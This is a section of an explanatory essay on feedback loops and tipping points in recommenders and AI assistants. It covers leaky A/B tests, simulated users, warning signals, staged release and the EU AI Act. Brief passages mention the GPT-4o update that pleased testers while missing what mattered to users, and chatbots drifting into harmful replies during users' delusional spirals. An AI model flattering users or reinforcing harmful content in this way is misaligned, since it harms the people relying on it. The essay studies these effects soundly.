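When a recommender learns from many people's data, what it shows some of them can affect what others watch. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed an experiment in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. In the other countries, people whose tastes overlapped with those of the first group also watched more recent content, probably because the recommender had learned from the first group which new items were appealing. This is a correlation between countries, so other differences between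 them may have contributed.

Users may also make steering easier for one another. For example, after many refusals, an algorithm might need less evidence to interpret the next one. Suppose the required horizon is 10 steps when nobody steers, and falls by half a step for every 10% of users who do. With the same spread of horizons, the share who steer settles at 40% instead of 20% and becomes twice as sensitive to changes in the requirement.

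If the requirement starts at 13 steps and falls by 1.2 steps for every 10% of users who steer, there are two stable outcomes. Either nobody steers, because 13 steps is too far for anyone, or everybody does, because the requirement has fallen to 1 step. The border between these outcomes is at 50% of users steering. A jump from one outcome to the other becomes possible when each additional 10% of users lowers the requirement by more than one step, because a one-step reduction is enough to bring in another 10%.

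### Short tests and long-run effects

Most companies predict the effects of a change with an A/B test. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that the long-run effect of a change rarely has the opposite sign to the short-run effect. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95% of the time.

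That is reassuring for an individual test, but large platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year. At the Netflix rate, about 500 of those would lead to a different decision after two months. Some effects take much longer to develop, and the table gives examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
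| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora changed the number of advertisements | Effects measured at two months | Effects could be more than twice as large after a year |

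None of these cases is known to involve a tipping point, and the evidence is selective. Companies usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so long experiments tend to have moderate effects. If a change did push a feedback loop past a tipping point, the company might well have stopped the test before anyone could record the long-run outcome.

The experts were also mainly discussing engagement and revenue. A test can predict those correctly and still miss what matters to users. This happened with the GPT-4o update, whose testers came back more often.

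Companies can extrapolate from a short test by fitting a curve to its results. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects ...* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) does this for users who joined a test at different times, assuming that the effect changes quickly at first and then levels off. It also estimates the value lost when users leave, because a change can look good at first and neutral later while driving people away. Assuming that the effect will level off is risky near a tipping point. In the worked example with a = 0.51, a curve that continued the slowdown of the first five months would level off at about 45%, but the true share falls to zero.

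A long-run holdout, in which the company withholds a change from a random group for a year or more and compares this group with everyone else, is safer. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment. But the holdout group often uses a model trained on everyone's data, so part of the change's effect reaches them anyway.

### When both groups train the same model

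This leak can even make the worse of two algorithms win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares algorithms that repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so it can get stuck on a bad option because it never tries the others again. An exploring algorithm sometimes tries the others, giving up a little reward each time.

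Suppose 60% of viewers like one video and 50% like another. The exploring algorithm picks a video at random for 10% of viewers, so its average is 59.5%. The greedy algorithm, running by itself, gets stuck on the worse video in one launch out of five, so its average is 58%. But in an A/B test with shared data, the greedy algorithm learns from the other's exploration and achieves 60%. The company therefore picks the greedy algorithm, and the launch ends the exploration it learned from during the test.

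Li and colleagues prove that the test can pick the worse algorithm in this way when that algorithm explores too little. If it explores too much, the test still picks the better one. They suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If overall performance falls as users move, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. In the example with the two videos, even a few remaining explorers might provide enough data, so the decline might not appear until the last stage.

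Training each algorithm only on its own group's data also removes the leak, but then each has less data than it would after a launch. Brennan and colleagues simulated this remedy and two others, one that assigns similar users to the same group and one that splits the catalogue as well as the users. All three reduced the bias overall, but each had drawbacks. Without them, the test overestimated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases.

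### Simulated users

A simulation avoids these problems because the researcher can give every user the new algorithm and simulate years of use. But the researcher also has to decide how users behave. In Brennan and colleagues' simulation, users prefer items that the algorithm ranks highly, and the relative performance of the remedies depended on how strong the researchers made this preference. Other simulations may rely on similar assumptions that nobody has varied.

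Researchers now often use language models to play the users instead of writing explicit rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People sent short messages in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They were also less polite than the simulators, gave less information at the start and complained more when something went wrong. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

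In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator changed an assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. With American participants, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The first difference may partly be chance, because the researchers classified each task using only five simulated runs. Chance is less likely to explain the second, because a retest would more likely have raised the success rate on those tasks towards the average than lowered it. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

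To predict a feedback loop, it is most relevant to know how much people rely on an AI's answers. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to use language models to reproduce an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up themselves. One small model always looked the answer up, while another nearly always relied on confident answers. The most accurate model's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Using the average human rate for every condition would have been off by 27.2 points.

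Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Simulated users can also be useful for easier questions. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites research in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

Errors that would make a forecast wrong near a threshold can still leave a ranking correct. If a loop's true gain is 0.9 and simulated users pass on 20% more of what the AI tells them than real people do, the simulated gain is 1.08, so the simulation predicts runaway growth in a loop that actually settles. Simulated users who are too similar can also produce a false jump. If they all had a horizon of 7 steps, they would start steering at the same moment, whereas real users would start at different times.

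### Slower recovery as a warning

Some tipping points have warning signs that can be detected without knowing the threshold. In the worked example, the share recovers from disturbances more slowly as a approaches 0.50. If random events disturb the share by the same amount every month, the correlation between one month's deviation and the next rises from about 0.4 at a = 0.40 to 0.8 at a = 0.49, and the deviations become about 50% larger.

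Measuring this takes a lot of data. Two years of monthly figures would be just about enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.8. An analyst would need about 12 years of them to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9, which corresponds to an a of 0.4975. Collecting data every hour helps a lot, but only if the product's users also adapt within hours.

Slower recovery can falsely suggest a tipping point. The version of the worked example where 15% of people always do the task themselves has no tipping point, yet disturbances shrink by 29% per round when the share is 60% and by only 12% when it is about 39%. That 12% is slower than the 20% per round in the original version at a = 0.49.

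The opposite error is also possible, because large shocks and rapid changes can tip a loop without any such slowing. An analyst can also miss a warning by looking for the wrong pattern. The navigation app's forecasts overshoot and alternate around the right value, so the correlation between successive deviations moves towards −1 as the app approaches its tipping point. A monitor that checks only for a rising positive correlation would not detect this change.

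### A formula for when a model's answers turn bad

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a more direct way to forecast when a language model will switch from giving good answers to bad ones, such as claiming that the Earth is flat.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its attention mechanism determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. Johnson and Huo represent pieces of text as vectors, or lists of numbers. B is the average of some typical good answers, D is the average of some typical bad ones, and P is any piece of the conversation so far. The dot product P · B, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how strongly P pulls the model towards B. The number of good pieces before the model turns is approximately

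n* = sum of (P · B − P · D) · exp(P · B / T) / ((B · D − B · B) · exp(B · B / T))

The sum covers the whole conversation so far, T depends on the model's design, and the result is rounded up. If the sum is negative, the model gives bad output immediately. If the sum is positive and B · D is larger than B · B, each piece of good output pulls the model slightly towards bad output, and it switches after n* pieces. If the sum is positive but B · D is not larger, good output reinforces itself and the model doesn't switch.

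In one of Johnson and Huo's illustrations, B is (0.8, 0) and D is (0.9, 0.5), so B · D is 0.72 and B · B is 0.64. The conversation consists of two copies of a neutral text, (0.4, −0.3), with two copies of another text between them. If the other text is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the model turns after one good piece. If it is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula with T = 1 gives four good pieces. What a user talks about beforehand can therefore delay or hasten the change.

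The researchers tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. It correctly predicted whether the output would turn immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13. The formula also handles negation poorly, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same vector as "The Earth is flat".

In a follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), Johnson and Huo report 19 correct predictions out of 21 for seven models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compare this result with a coin toss, an easier standard. The 21 cases come from only three questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people.

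The follow-up also analyses 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs of people who experienced delusional spirals. The share of harmful content earlier in the conversation was the best predictor of whether the next reply would be harmful. Whether the user's preceding message was harmful also mattered, while the length of the conversation had practically no effect by itself. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones. The analysis tests which factors matter, but not whether n* gives the right number of good replies.

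Even a perfect version of the formula would cover only half of the loop. It takes the conversation as given, so it can be recalculated after each message but can't predict the user's next one. It also leaves out how the user's beliefs change and how the company retrains the model. Its most promising use may be as an alarm during a conversation, if somebody has defined good and bad answers in advance and has access to the model's internal vectors.

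### Releasing an assistant without a precise forecast

A company that can't predict which outcome will occur can still find the tipping points between outcomes. It can run a model of the loop from many starting points and with many values of each uncertain parameter, then report how the outcome varies across the runs. The table shows these results for the worked example.

| a | Start at 90% | Start at 50% | Start at 30% |
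|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 0.49 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows that an a of 0.49 isn't safe for a profession where the habit is already rare. An analyst who only started at 90% would think it was safe for everyone.

A laptop can quickly run such a sweep with equations. Ten values for each of three parameters and 20 starting points make 20,000 runs. With 230 people per run, as in Macy's experiment, the same sweep would need 4.6 million participants. Experiments with people are therefore best reserved for the parameter values and starting points where the model's outcome flips. The sweep can't reveal a feedback that the model leaves out, so it is worth repeating with different models.

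Releasing the assistant in stages provides real data, but the early stages can be misleading. One example is the video site with visitors who watch 1.05 extra minutes for every minute it predicts. If the site uses its predictions for only 10% of visitors but trains on everybody, average viewing settles at 1.1 minutes. It settles at 2.1 minutes with half of the visitors and at 18 minutes with 90%. If the site uses its predictions for everyone, average viewing keeps rising until people run out of time.

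A forecaster who knew the form of this loop could predict the problem in advance. One divided by the average viewing time falls in a straight line as the release widens, from 0.895 at 10% of visitors to 0.475 at 50%. Extended, the line reaches zero at 95%, where viewing time would grow without limit. The forecast requires each stage of the release to last long enough for viewing time to settle near its resting point. A single retraining closes about 90% of the gap to that point when the release covers 10% of visitors, but closing the same share takes about 41 retrainings when it covers 90%.

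Small, slow updates prevent overshooting, but they only delay a self-reinforcing change. The delay gives people more time to notice the change, although in the lock-in model everything would look fine to those inside the feedback loop.

The company also needs to be able to return both the model and its users to their earlier state. To check whether users recover, it could withdraw the assistant from a few randomly chosen teams and compare them with teams that never had it. The teams must be separate enough to have their own feedback loops, since people who lose the assistant may depend on colleagues who still have it. The company should repeat the check at every stage because recovery can quickly become impossible. In the worked example, going back works in round 15 but fails in round 16.

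Teams that never get the assistant can do more than serve as a comparison. In the worked example, they play the part of the people who always do the task themselves, so a permanent holdout of more than one ninth of the profession would remove the tipping point. (This might be hard to justify to the people in it if the assistant is any good.)

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect what the system later takes in (European Commission, *Article 15*). They will also have to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide on university admissions, but an ordinary music recommender would normally fall outside the rule.

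The rule doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed it in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards had appeared, and it covers quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the requirements for high-risk uses such as these will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

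*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the rule explicitly covers only systems that continue to learn. A fixed model can also change the people it makes predictions about and become less accurate as a result. Nolte and colleagues think developers may still have to deal with this, because Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't define that word or give a way to measure consistency.

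Article 15's reference to biased outputs may also miss harm from accurate advice. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, the assistant's advice is accurate, and the harm arises because people stop learning. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but these concern the system's performance. A developer could have a working backup of the model and never check whether users can still manage without it.
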